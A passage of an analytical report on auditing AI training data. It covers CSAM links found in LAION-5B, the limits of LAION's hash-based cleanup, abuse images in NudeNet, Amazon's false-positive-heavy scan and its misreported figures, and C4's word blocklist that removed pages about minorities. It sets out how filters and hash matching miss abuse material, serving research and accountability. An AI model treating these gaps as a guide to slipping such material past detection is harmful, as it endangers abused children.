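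Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number, allowing for all the causes, was two to five times what he had found. He did not specify whether he was multiplying the confirmed items, which would give about 2,000 to 5,000, or the suspected ones, which would give about 6,500 to 16,000. The 2,236 links that LAION later matched can't establish the true number, because hash lists contain only known images.

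The audit showed that LAION-5B linked to CSAM and gave a minimum count. It can't be used to estimate how prevalent CSAM was in the dataset, because Thiel did not draw a random sample. Thorn's classifier led to some previously unidentified images, but there is no way to know what share of such images in the dataset it found.

In *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023), Thiel says that he scanned only LAION-5B. He suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. He expected some readers to treat his findings as an argument against open projects, but he could carry out the audit only because LAION had published its data.

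### Why LAION's filter missed them

Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's filter undoubtedly removed some abuse material. He attributed what it missed partly to the category words that CLIP compared with each image. Some of the words made sense, he said, but at least one was a legal term for being too young, and he doubted that a vision model really understands such a term. CLIP learned to connect words with pictures from captions. People rarely note in captions whether someone is legally an adult, and those who publish abuse images don't label them with that word either.

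Age is also hard to judge from a picture. Even C3P's professional analysts need a category for images in which they can't determine a person's age.

Most of the confirmed images had an unsafe score above 0.9. LAION's records show that Thiel put most of them above 0.95 and in February 2024 supplied hashes for 92 that scored below 0.95. Those 92 are 9% of the confirmed images or 3% of the suspected ones, depending on which group he meant. LAION elsewhere gives 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches, which is hard to reconcile with those 92. The classifier had therefore identified most of these images as sexual, but a high score alone did not lead to removal. The pipeline also had to detect that these images showed children, and it failed to do so.

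Thiel chose his first candidates for their high scores, so most of his finds would be expected to have high scores too. The neighbour search and the exact hashes reduce this bias because neither depends directly on the score, but many of the neighbours came from starting images chosen by score. The audit was much less likely to find an abuse image that the classifier had rated as harmless. It therefore doesn't show that deleting everything above 0.9 would have removed most of the CSAM in LAION-5B.

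The audit also does not show the recall of LAION's removal steps, which nobody can estimate without the unfiltered data. For example, 1,000 remaining abuse images would mean a recall of 90% if the pipeline had removed 9,000, but about 9% if it had removed 100.

Thiel's main criticism is that LAION never compared its images with a list of known abuse images. He told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed "100% of all known samples" while assembling the dataset. This is somewhat too optimistic, because matching can miss heavily altered copies and can only find images already known at the time of the check.

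Thiel describes the same difficulty on social media, where some of the images were still online. Platforms usually check a picture when a user uploads it, so a picture can stay online if it was uploaded before the platform introduced these checks or before its hash was added to the database. A dataset builder who checks the images once will also miss any that child-protection organisations identify later.

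Getting access to the lists also takes some effort. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a user called mattmdjaga asked about another LAION dataset on Hugging Face. A member of LAION replied that the dataset had probably gone through a filter for sexual content, but that he did not believe LAION had access to all of NCMEC's hashes. But C3P offers companies a free matching service, and LAION obtained lists from C3P and the IWF after the audit, so it could probably have asked earlier.

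In its first response, LAION (2023) called its filters "rigorous" and referred readers to its 2021 description of them. It did not answer when Jones asked how the images had got past the filters. In 2024, LAION accepted that current filters alone are "not reliable enough" and recommended hash lists to other dataset builders.

Common Crawl's archive supplied the links, but Rich Skrenta, who heads the organisation, held LAION responsible for checking and filtering the material it used, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). In practice, this left LAION and whoever downloaded the images to do the checking.

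### The withdrawal and the dispute over disclosure

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It called the removal temporary, and The Register reported that it planned to restore the datasets in the second half of January. The cleaned version did not appear until the end of August 2024. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION also said that European data-protection law requires the immediate deletion of CSAM data.

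The withdrawal did not affect copies that other people already had. Thiel had at first hoped to find and delete the illegal links, but he came to see that deleting them would reveal which they were. The sites that host such datasets record every change, so if LAION had deleted only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of abuse images. He told 404 Media that the datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", though there might be a case for keeping copies for research.

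In August 2024, LAION complained that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for "many weeks or even months". LAION argued that researchers who find a security problem normally tell the organisation concerned first, so that it can act before the problem becomes public. Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report. This is compatible with LAION's account if the copy came from a journalist.

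Thiel told 404 Media at the time that he had not been in touch with LAION before the release, but did not explain why. He said he did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha". When LAION released the cleaned dataset, he praised its improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Neither he nor the Stanford Internet Observatory appears to have answered the complaint in public.

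Stanford had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, and the pictures were already being removed from the hosting sites when the report came out. This arguably helps the victims more than withdrawing a dataset, because once a picture is removed, the link to it stops working in every copy of the dataset. But Stanford could also have told LAION earlier. LAION withdrew its datasets within a day of hearing about the report, so an earlier warning would probably have taken them offline weeks sooner.

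But Thiel had some reason to doubt that a private warning would work. The person who approached him had made no progress, and the user who reported an entry in August 2022 had waited seven months for a reply. By December 2023, LAION faced both confirmed matches and questions from Bloomberg, and it is hard to tell which made it act so quickly.

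## Later matching against larger lists

Thiel had examined about 0.5% of LAION-5B's entries. After withdrawing its datasets in December 2023, LAION spent eight months checking the whole collection against lists of known abuse images. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

LAION could cover so many entries because it did not need the pictures. It compared the cryptographic hashes it had computed in early 2023 with hashes of known abuse images, so nobody had to open a link or look at anything. The lists reached LAION between February and April 2024:

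| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel (Stanford) | 3,114 | 1,714 |

C3P and the IWF together supplied 16.2 million hashes. LAION counts 2,236 matching links in total. This is less than the sum of the rows because some links matched more than one list.

Thiel's hashes matched so often because they came from his own search of LAION-5B. C3P's list produced about one match per 12,000 hashes, and the IWF's about one per 120,000. LAION doesn't explain the difference, but C3P's analysts had confirmed many of Thiel's finds and may have added them to their list before LAION received it, which would have raised the number of matches. The IWF first sent 1.5 million hashes and later a broader selection of 2.2 million, but the extra 700,000 produced only six more matches, and the IWF's list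 of hashed web addresses added one more.

### Two cleaned versions

Thiel had doubted that anyone could repair the dataset without revealing which links were illegal. LAION addressed this by removing millions of harmless links along with the illegal ones.

LAION released two versions of Re-LAION-5B. Re-LAION-5B-research leaves out the matched links and every link that has both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in its text. Child-protection organisations recommended the words. This removes about 65 million links, or 1.1% of the dataset, and about one in 29,000 of them is a match. Re-LAION-5B-research-safe also leaves out every link with a score above 0.45, whatever its text, which brings the total removed to 176 million links, or 3%. LAION chose 0.45 after looking at images from earlier snapshots of the dataset and judging that this threshold removed most of the sexual images.

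LAION's totals don't quite add up. It says Re-LAION-5B has 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original, but the larger of the two cuts accounts for only 176 million. This is a guess, but LAION may also have dropped links whose images it couldn't hash in 2023. That would fit its statement that the new release contains only links it has checked.

The matching also provides better evidence about the unsafe score than Thiel's search, which favoured high-scoring links. LAION compared the hashes with entries of every score and still reports that the overwhelming majority of matches scored above 0.99. Even if all 92 lower-scoring samples that Thiel described are among the 2,236 matches, about 96% of the matches scored above 0.95. Some of the bias remains, however, because Thiel's finds make up three-quarters of the matches. The roughly 500 links that matched C3P's list but not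 Thiel's would be more informative, but LAION does not publish their scores separately.

If the pattern holds for abuse images that are on no list, the research-safe version protects against them much better. The research version keeps high-scoring images whose captions look innocent, which would include any unlisted abuse images with neutral captions. The research-safe version removes those images as long as the classifier recognises them as sexual. A simple threshold on a score that LAION published in 2022 therefore probably removes more unlisted abuse images than matching against 16.2 million hashes does.

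None of this changes copies that people made before December 2023. LAION urges owners of those copies to switch to the new release, or to compare their copy with it and delete anything the new release lacks. Aubin and colleagues did something similar for MONET. LAION can't make owners do either, and it doesn't report how many have. Nor can it change models that have already been trained. An early version of Stable Diffusion was still popular for making explicit images in 2023. TRT World's *AI image-generators conceal dangerous content of child exploitation* quotes C3P's Lloyd Richardson as saying of that model, "We can't take that back," because many people have it on their own machines.

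### Whether 2,236 is an upper limit

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" for links to potential CSAM known to C3P and the IWF in July 2024. It concludes that the number of links to suspected CSAM in LAION-5B was around one to two thousand "and not larger", and that this refutes claims of many thousands.

The conclusion omits an important qualification that Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, included when he announced the release. In 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024), he describes the dataset as cleaned of links to suspected CSAM known to LAION's two partners. Other organisations also keep lists. NCMEC had one with more than 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025 and shared it with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. LAION does not name NCMEC among its sources, though some of NCMEC's hashes may have reached LAION through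 Thiel, who had access to them.

LAION's main argument for a lower number is that many of the matched links are dead. Hotlines work to get known images taken down, and *Disrupting the worldwide spread of child sexual abuse material*, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), reports that Project Arachnid sent nearly 50 million removal notices in eight years. LAION reasons that because Stanford found 1,008 live links in December 2023 using the same C3P information, the other 1,228 are very likely dead.

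Dead links count as much as live ones in judging what LAION's filter let through. Many of the 2,236 matched links are probably dead and give no image to someone who downloads the dataset today, but people who downloaded the images in 2022 received pictures from links that have since died. The number of dead links among the matches also doesn't show how many abuse images went unmatched. Those images are more likely to still be online, because no hotline has asked anyone to remove them.

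LAION's own counts also cast doubt on the claim that Stanford used the same information. The three counts add up to 2,861, 625 more than the 2,236 distinct links. C3P's and Stanford's sets therefore have 625 links in common if none of the IWF's 18 links is on another list, and 607 if all 18 are. Either way, about 1,100 of the 1,714 Stanford links were not on C3P's list. Stanford found its links largely with PhotoDNA and a classifier, and C3P's role was to confirm them. Some of the 1,228 links may therefore be live ones that C3P's analysts could not confirm.

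### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many items are missing from two incomplete lists, based on how much the lists overlap. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

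Here, C3P's list is the first catch and Stanford's the second. If the two are independent, the share of Stanford's links that C3P's list also caught should equal the share of all such links that C3P's list caught:

overlap ÷ 1,714 = 1,129 ÷ total

total = 1,129 × 1,714 ÷ overlap

The estimated total is about 3,100 with an overlap of 625, or about 3,200 with an overlap of 607. The calculation uses only LAION's published counts, but LAION does not make it. It suggests that the list of 2,236 links misses about 900 others. Chance alone would shift the estimate by only about 130 in either direction, but errors in the method's several assumptions could shift it much further.

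The estimate requires each count to contain only distinct links. LAION reports "matches" and does not say whether a link can appear twice in one count. If the 1,714 included 100 repeats, the true overlap would be smaller and the estimate would rise to about 3,500.

The lists are also not independent. A widely circulated picture is more likely to be on any list, and C3P's analysts had seen Stanford's matches before LAION received C3P's hashes. Both facts make the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is probably too low.

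Stanford's list may also contain errors, since C3P had confirmed fewer than a third of Thiel's suspected items. Those errors would lower the estimate instead. If 300 of the links that only Stanford's hashes matched were harmless, the estimate would fall to about 2,600 and LAION's 2,236 to about 1,900. That would still leave 600 to 700 links missing.

Finally, the estimate covers only images that had some chance of being on such a list. Overlap between lists can't reveal an image that no hotline has seen.

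The results for Stanford's list are a more direct sign that the matching missed something. Thiel supplied 3,114 different hashes, close to the 3,226 suspected items he had reported, but they matched only 1,714 links. One hash can match several links, so at least 1,400 hashes matched nothing. LAION doesn't comment on this.

Some websites may have changed their files between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and that autumn, when Thiel searched. LAION may also have failed to download some of the images. In either case, LAION-5B would have contained a link to a suspected image that Stanford's hash could not match. C3P's list may have caught some of these links, but only about 500 links matched C3P's list and not Stanford's. If each unmatched hash belongs to one link, about 900 are still unaccounted for, which is close to the capture–recapture estimate. But part of Thiel's list may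 not have come from LAION-5B, in which case the unmatched hashes would be much weaker evidence of missed links.

The figure of 2,236 is best read as the number of links that matched the lists LAION had. LAION's data are compatible with several thousand abuse images.

### Exact and perceptual matching

Much of the uncertainty comes from LAION's reliance on cryptographic hashes. One photograph can circulate as dozens of resized or recompressed files, each with a different hash, and a list has to include every hash to match them all. This may be partly why 16.2 million hashes matched so few links.

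Perceptual hashes would have caught many of these copies, but computing them requires the pictures themselves. LAION could have downloaded the pictures again, including the illegal ones, or sent billions of links to a matching service like the one Thiel used. At its default speed, that service was far too slow for so many links. A dataset builder could avoid this choice by computing perceptual hashes while assembling the dataset, when it already has to process every picture to obtain a CLIP embedding.

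Cryptographic hashes produce practically no false matches. With perceptual hashes, someone has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Loosening that threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more harmless pictures.

### Abuse images in a dataset for detecting nudity

Researchers use NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, image-hosting services and pornographic sites, to train software for detecting nudity. C3P's analysts had the images and were legally allowed to look at them, so they did not have to rely on stored hashes when they examined the dataset.

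The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) used image matching and manual review in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. It found nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of these show identified or known victims. Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025) reports this as more than 120 victims, but several images may show the same person. C3P did not search for abuse images it had not seen before, so the dataset may contain more.

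This is about one image in a thousand. The sexual part of LAION-5B, roughly 175 million links with an unsafe score above 0.5, had 2,236 matches, or one in 78,000. NudeNet's rate is therefore about 75 times higher. Its sources may well have been worse. C3P also counted a broader category of images, and its analysts could recognise pictures whose files were not on any list. The comparison can't show how much LAION missed, but it is another reason not to treat matching by cryptographic hash as complete.

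At one in a thousand, the images were common enough that ordinary inspection could have uncovered the problem. Someone who looked at about 3,100 random images from NudeNet would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one that C3P later identified, though they might not have recognised it.

The dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works C3P examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Some researchers therefore probably had illegal images on their computers without knowing it. A tool for keeping sexual images out of other collections had also been trained on images of abuse.

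C3P sent the site's administrators a removal notice, and the identified images are no longer available there. As with LAION-5B, the removal doesn't affect copies downloaded earlier. C3P recommends that distributors check their datasets with organisations that can verify images, and that research ethics boards ask where a project's training data comes from.

### Amazon's scan of its training data

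Some companies check their training data for abuse images themselves. In 2025, Amazon scanned material from the public web before training its models, using a much looser standard than LAION's, and reported 1,098,047 possible abuse images and videos to NCMEC. The CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system, received 1.5 million AI-related reports that year. It had received 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

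Bloomberg first reported the details in an investigation that NDTV Profit (2026) republished. An Amazon spokesperson said that an automatic tool had compared the content with a database of known abuse material. About 99.97% of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". Amazon had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which led to "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon presumably used perceptual hashes, since only they need such a threshold.

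Amazon later had people review the reports, and they confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM. The other 1,093,671 were false positives. In an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) confirmed these figures and said it had retracted the mistaken reports. The confirmed share was 0.4%, compared with 31% for Thiel's suspected items.

The scan nevertheless wrongly flagged only a small share of harmless items. Amazon says that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless item in 1,800. Abuse images are so rare on the public web that even this error rate produced about 250 false alarms for every true find. On the same assumption, Amazon's confirmed finds were at most one in 457,000 items. If the total was ten billion, the rate would be one in 2.3 million, close to LAION's, but Amazon does not publish the exact number of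 items scanned.

Amazon removed everything the tool flagged, and a loose threshold makes sense for that purpose. It makes less sense for reports to NCMEC, because somebody has to deal with each one, but Amazon used the same threshold for both. Amazon now has people review what the tool finds on the public web before it submits a report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon also says that additional filtering has substantially reduced its false positives. If it removes fewer items from its training data as a result, it may also miss more abuse images, and it has not published any estimate of recall.

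The reports contained very little about where the material came from. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that this made them useless for finding offenders or getting the images taken down. Amazon replied that it had told NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, because the data came from third parties (Engadget, *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, 2026).

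According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC told Grassley in March that an Amazon representative had described the systems as designed not to keep information about the content or the user. That may be true of the reports as Amazon designed them, but some of the information evidently existed, because Amazon wrote to Grassley a month later that it had identified web addresses for the confirmed items "where available" and given them to NCMEC. Amazon now includes source addresses and file names in its reports.

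Amazon's scan was not an independent audit. The company chose the data, the database and the threshold, and arrived at the figure of 4,376 through its own review. No outsider has checked that review or examined what remained in the training data. Stanford's audit counted some of what a filter had missed, whereas Amazon's figures cover only what its filter caught. Neither is enough to calculate recall.

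The scan gives evidence about data that outsiders can't see. Schuhmann and colleagues had argued that companies collect their closed data in much the same way as LAION, and Amazon's confirmed finds show that the same kind of illegal material reaches at least one such company. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they also scan training data and have reported potential CSAM. NCMEC lists more than 12,000 reports that companies other than Amazon made in 2025 about CSAM in training data, although one of its officials had told Bloomberg that those companies made just "a handful". The items in these reports are also only suspected CSAM unless somebody has confirmed them.

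### How the reports were misread

NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, but many people thought they did. The New York Times published the figures in July under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet.

Riana Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The year before, she had co-written a study of AI-generated abuse images that included interviews with companies and NCMEC. She mainly criticised the CyberTipline form for having a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it whether a model had produced an image, a user had tried to produce one, or training data contained a known abuse image. NCMEC could not tell these cases apart unless the company added an explanation. Pfefferkorn calculates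 that at least 78% of the reports with the box ticked in that half-year involved no AI-generated material.

The misunderstanding lasted six months and influenced politics. A press release for a Senate bill cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated abuse material was increasing at an alarming rate. The newspaper had issued a correction a day after publication, but Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction mentioned only AI-generated material and attempts to create it, not training data.

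Pfefferkorn also criticises Amazon for sending reports that it knew to be mostly unusable without explaining what they were. NCMEC told her that it was modernising the form but depended on what companies entered, and that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before. She asks why it had not found out sooner, since the daily average from Amazon's AI division had risen from 84 reports in 2024 to more than 2,000.

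Her letter shows how easy it is to mistake a suspected match for a confirmed one. She first described all 380,000 reports as matches to known abuse images, then added in an update the next day that many probably weren't CSAM. If the later share of 0.4% also applies to the first half of the year, only about 1,500 of the reports were CSAM.

NCMEC has since separated the categories in its published figures. Excluding Amazon's reports, more than 182,000 reports in 2025 concerned people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. That is far fewer than the headlines suggested, but more than all the AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2024.

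## What C4's blocklist removed and what it left

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the best-known audit of C4, Dodge and colleagues found that the dataset's blocklist had removed many harmless pages, especially pages about or by minorities. The audit is mainly about these wrongful removals, while the audits of LAION-5B looked for content that a filter had let through. Dodge and colleagues did not report any illegal content, so citing their study as the text counterpart of the Stanford search would be misleading.

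### Rebuilding C4 with and without the blocklist

Google published code for making C4 but did not offer the dataset as a download. Running that code costs thousands of dollars. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr cites an interview in which one of C4's creators said Google's legal team had not allowed them to release the text.

Dodge and colleagues, several of them at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, provided the missing download. They published three versions, which differ only in the filters applied. Tokens here are roughly words and punctuation marks:

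| Version | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| All filters (C4 itself) | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

The blocklist's effect is the difference between the last two rows. It removed 7.6% of the documents (30 million) but 21% of the tokens (42 billion). The removed pages averaged 1,400 tokens, about three times the average of 430 for the pages that stayed.

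Longer pages are more likely to be removed because a single listed word anywhere on a page is enough to remove it. Suppose 6% of pages of a certain length contain a listed word. If the words are spread evenly, 46% of pages ten times as long will contain one (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Real pages don't follow this pattern exactly, but the rule will still tend to remove a larger share of court judgments, medical reviews and book chapters than of short posts.

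Dodge and colleagues documented C4 at the three levels they recommend for web datasets: where the text came from, what the included text is like, and what the filters excluded.

### Sources and included text

Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website, and another patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers also ranked high. US military websites contributed 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages, or 0.02% of the dataset. The British armed forces and defence ministry added another 1.2 million.

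In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% came from servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each had 0.1% or less, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that server location is a rough guide to where authors live, since many websites rent space in foreign data centres.

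C4 was meant to contain natural English, but software produced some of its text. Google's patent site automatically translates foreign patents into English. Just over 10% of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in another language, though people may have translated some of these. Software also extracted the text of some older patents from scanned pages, a process that introduces spelling mistakes and drops words.

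Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for items from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. A model trained on a test's answers can repeat them instead of solving the task. The researchers counted only exact matches, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, so their figures are minimums that exclude reworded copies. For tests that ask a model to write text, C4 contained between 2% and 25% of the reference answers, depending on the test, including 1,756 of the 11,334 one-sentence news summaries in XSum. For the tests in GLUE, a popular language-understanding collection, C4 contained from under 2% to 54% of the questions or passages, but without the answers.

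Finally, Dodge and colleagues checked whether C4 could explain a known bias. A question-answering model built on T5, which Google had trained on C4, tended to associate Jewish people with positive descriptions and Arab people with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. The gap in C4 is consistent with the model having learned the bias from its data, but the researchers say they have not shown a causal link. None of C4's rules addressed this kind of bias.

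### What the blocklist removed

To see what kinds of pages the blocklist had removed, Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of them. They represented each page by its most distinctive words, those frequent on that page but rare on others. They then used an algorithm to group pages with similar vocabularies into 50 clusters.

Only 16 of the 50 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the sampled pages. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the same shares hold for all 30 million removed pages, about 21 million were outside the sexual clusters.

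Not all 21 million were harmless, however. Some clusters consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, but Dodge and colleagues don't give their size. The 31% therefore estimates the blocklist's precision for sexual content only, and its precision for offensive content in general must be higher. The clusters are also approximate, since a sex education page might share enough vocabulary with pornography to end up in the same cluster. Dodge and colleagues doubt that even human annotators would fully agree on which pages were inappropriate.

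They next asked which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. They searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares two probabilities:

PMI = log (probability of removal if the page mentions the term ÷ probability of removal for any page)

A value of zero means that pages with the term are removed as often as other pages, and a positive value means they are removed more often. The terms with the highest values were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". Terms for race and ethnicity had lower values. Since "heterosexual" is near the top, the blocklist seems to have affected discussion of sexual orientation generally, though most such discussion probably concerns sexual minorities.

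Dodge and colleagues then read 50 removed pages for each of the words "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. With so few pages, the true shares could be about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removed pages with these words were therefore sexual or offensive. Similarly, Birhane and colleagues had found that LAION-400M captions with words for certain groups of women often came with sexual vocabulary. If a group's name appears often in online pornography, a filter for pornography will remove many pages that mention the group, and a crude filter will remove ordinary pages too.

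The removal rates by dialect are the study's most striking numbers. Dodge and colleagues could not identify the authors of web pages, and thought it ethically questionable to try. They used an existing model that estimates from a text's wording which variety of English it is in. Other researchers had trained it on 60 million tweets, using US census data for the places where people had posted them. The blocklist removed:

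- 42% of pages in African American English
- 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English
- 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English
- 7.2% of pages in other English

After filtering, 97.8% of C4's documents were in White-aligned English, 0.07% in African American English and 0.09% in Hispanic-aligned English. The blocklist explains little of this imbalance. The 0.07% is about 256,000 documents. If the blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English, there were about 440,000 before, which is still only 0.11% of the version without the blocklist. Either African American English had already become rare at an earlier stage, such as the crawl or the other cleaning rules, or the dialect model failed to detect it on web pages.

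The model may also have distorted the removal rates. Web pages are not written like tweets, and if the model treats certain swear words as signs of a dialect, it will assign more pages with listed words to that dialect. Dodge and colleagues do not test for this. The blocklist itself still likely had some effect, because it includes a reclaimed slur that people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

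"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" predicts that models trained on C4 will perform poorly on text from and about the minority groups affected by the blocklist, but it does not test this by training a model with and without the blocklist. The blocklist certainly had a smaller effect on how T5 splits words. T5 divides text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and Google built the English part of that vocabulary from C4 after filtering. Since "sex" no longer occurred there, T5 has to read the word as "s" and "ex".

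### Why a word match makes both kinds of error

A blocklist checks whether a string of letters is present, regardless of what the word means in context, whether the writer is quoting someone, or what the rest of the page is about. C4's list includes "sex", which appears in pornography but also in medical advice, discrimination law and the phrase "same-sex marriage".

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences from a standard collection of news text that contain words common on blocklists. In one, someone "reportedly called" a woman a terrorist. Another condemns, or at least describes, the use of violence and intimidation to force a political ultimatum. A third is abuse of gay people. Word matching treats all three the same way. C4's blocklist also removes writing about biology, rejecting about half the pages of a collection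 examined in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) because they discuss sexual selection, the part of evolutionary theory that deals with competition for mates.

According to Orr, engineers at the image company Shutterstock compiled the list of more than 400 words to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search box. In C4, a mistaken match removes an entire page rather than a single search suggestion.

The creator of C4 whom Orr interviewed in 2022 explained why the team used the blocklist anyway. None of the nine engineers who developed T5 was responsible for the dataset, and none wanted to decide what counted as acceptable web content. Google would not have let them release a list of their own. A public list avoided both problems and was "the best bad option". The creator said the removal of pages about minorities was "somewhat expected but not intended", so the team had foreseen at least part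 of what Dodge and colleagues later measured.

The blocklist also misses harmful pages that contain none of the listed words, which can include politely worded racism and sexual innuendo. Baack (2024) notes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that the list concentrates on pornography, so it is unlikely to catch other problems such as conspiracy theories.

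Dodge and colleagues argue that such pages get through but do not count them, so their study does not estimate the blocklist's recall. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a word list marked only 0.01% of C4's documents as toxic, while a classifier marked 5.75%. The difference hints at how much the blocklist may have missed, though the classifier also makes errors.

### C4 by website

In April 2023, the Washington Post published an analysis of the websites in C4. Two of the journalists, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, describe their method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound*. The Allen Institute first sent them a list of the 1,000 largest sites, which the journalists planned to sort by hand. Those sites held only 8% of the tokens, so the journalists asked for the rest and received a list of 15.7 million sites.

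That is about 23 pages per site. (Dodge and colleagues write in their introduction that C4 comes from more than 365 million domains, but their table gives 365 million as the number of documents.) Chen and Schaul merged the mobile and language versions of each site and ranked the sites by tokens. Similarweb, a company that analyses web traffic, had categories for about 10 million of the sites. The journalists reorganised these categories by hand and spent days going through offensive site names. They also built a public search tool after finding their own personal websites in the data.

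The four largest sites were Google Patents (0.46% of all tokens), Wikipedia (0.19%), Scribd (0.07%) and the New York Times (0.06%), according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*. The Russian state broadcaster RT and the far-right news site Breitbart were in the top 200.

The Post also found several sites that a reader might not expect in a "clean" corpus:

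- **Extremism and harassment.** Stormfront, a forum for white supremacists, ranked 27,505th. 4chan, a message board full of conspiracy theories, ranked 484,297th. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, had 0.00004% of the tokens.
- **Piracy.** Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, points to b-ok.org, which offered pirated e-books until the US Justice Department seized it in 2022.
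- **Personal data.** Two of the largest sites held voter registration databases for Colorado and Florida. C4 also contained half a million personal blogs.

A site's rank gives little indication of how much text it contributed. The programmer Simon Willison reports that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens. Stormfront ranked above it and therefore contributed more text, while 4chan contributed less. Kiwi Farms contributed about 62,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. These are tiny amounts in a dataset of 156 billion tokens, though that doesn't show whether they affect a model trained on it.

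A site's name is also weak evidence of what its pages contain. The Stormfront pages in C4 had passed the blocklist, so they contained none of the listed words, but they could be anything from racist propaganda to threads about forum software, and someone would have to read them to find out. The voter sites may have contributed individual records or just instructions for registering, and Gizmodo says only that private citizens' data may be included. The respectable sites at the top of the ranking include Scribd, where anyone can upload a document.

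Automatic site categories add further errors. A third of the sites had no category, often because they had gone offline, and these sites may well differ from those still online. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites on commonly used lists of adult and fraudulent sites. A count by category can also be far too low. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports sexually explicit text in CommonPool image captions from sites that Cloudflare classed as unsafe for work. Of 400,000 captioned images, 4,104 came from such sites, and 1,038 of these remained after a CLIP-based quality filter. The paper calls these numbers "a substantial lower bound" because the audit covered only English text and ignored the images and any explicit text on other sites.

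The Post also searched the text and found 72,000 mentions of "swastika". Orr points out that the word is on the blocklist, so C4 should not contain it. Neither he nor the journalists explain the discrepancy. The Post may have searched the version without the blocklist, or somebody may have added the word to the public list after Google built C4. Until someone checks, it is too early to count these mentions as failures of the filter. The count also doesn't show how many of the pages were offensive, because histories of the Second World War and articles about Hinduism use the word too.

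Taking down a web page does not remove its text from C4, because C4 contains the text itself, not just links to the material as LAION-5B does. Jesse Dodge told Scientific American that text scraped from a public website in 2018 will remain available "whether the site or post has been taken down or not".
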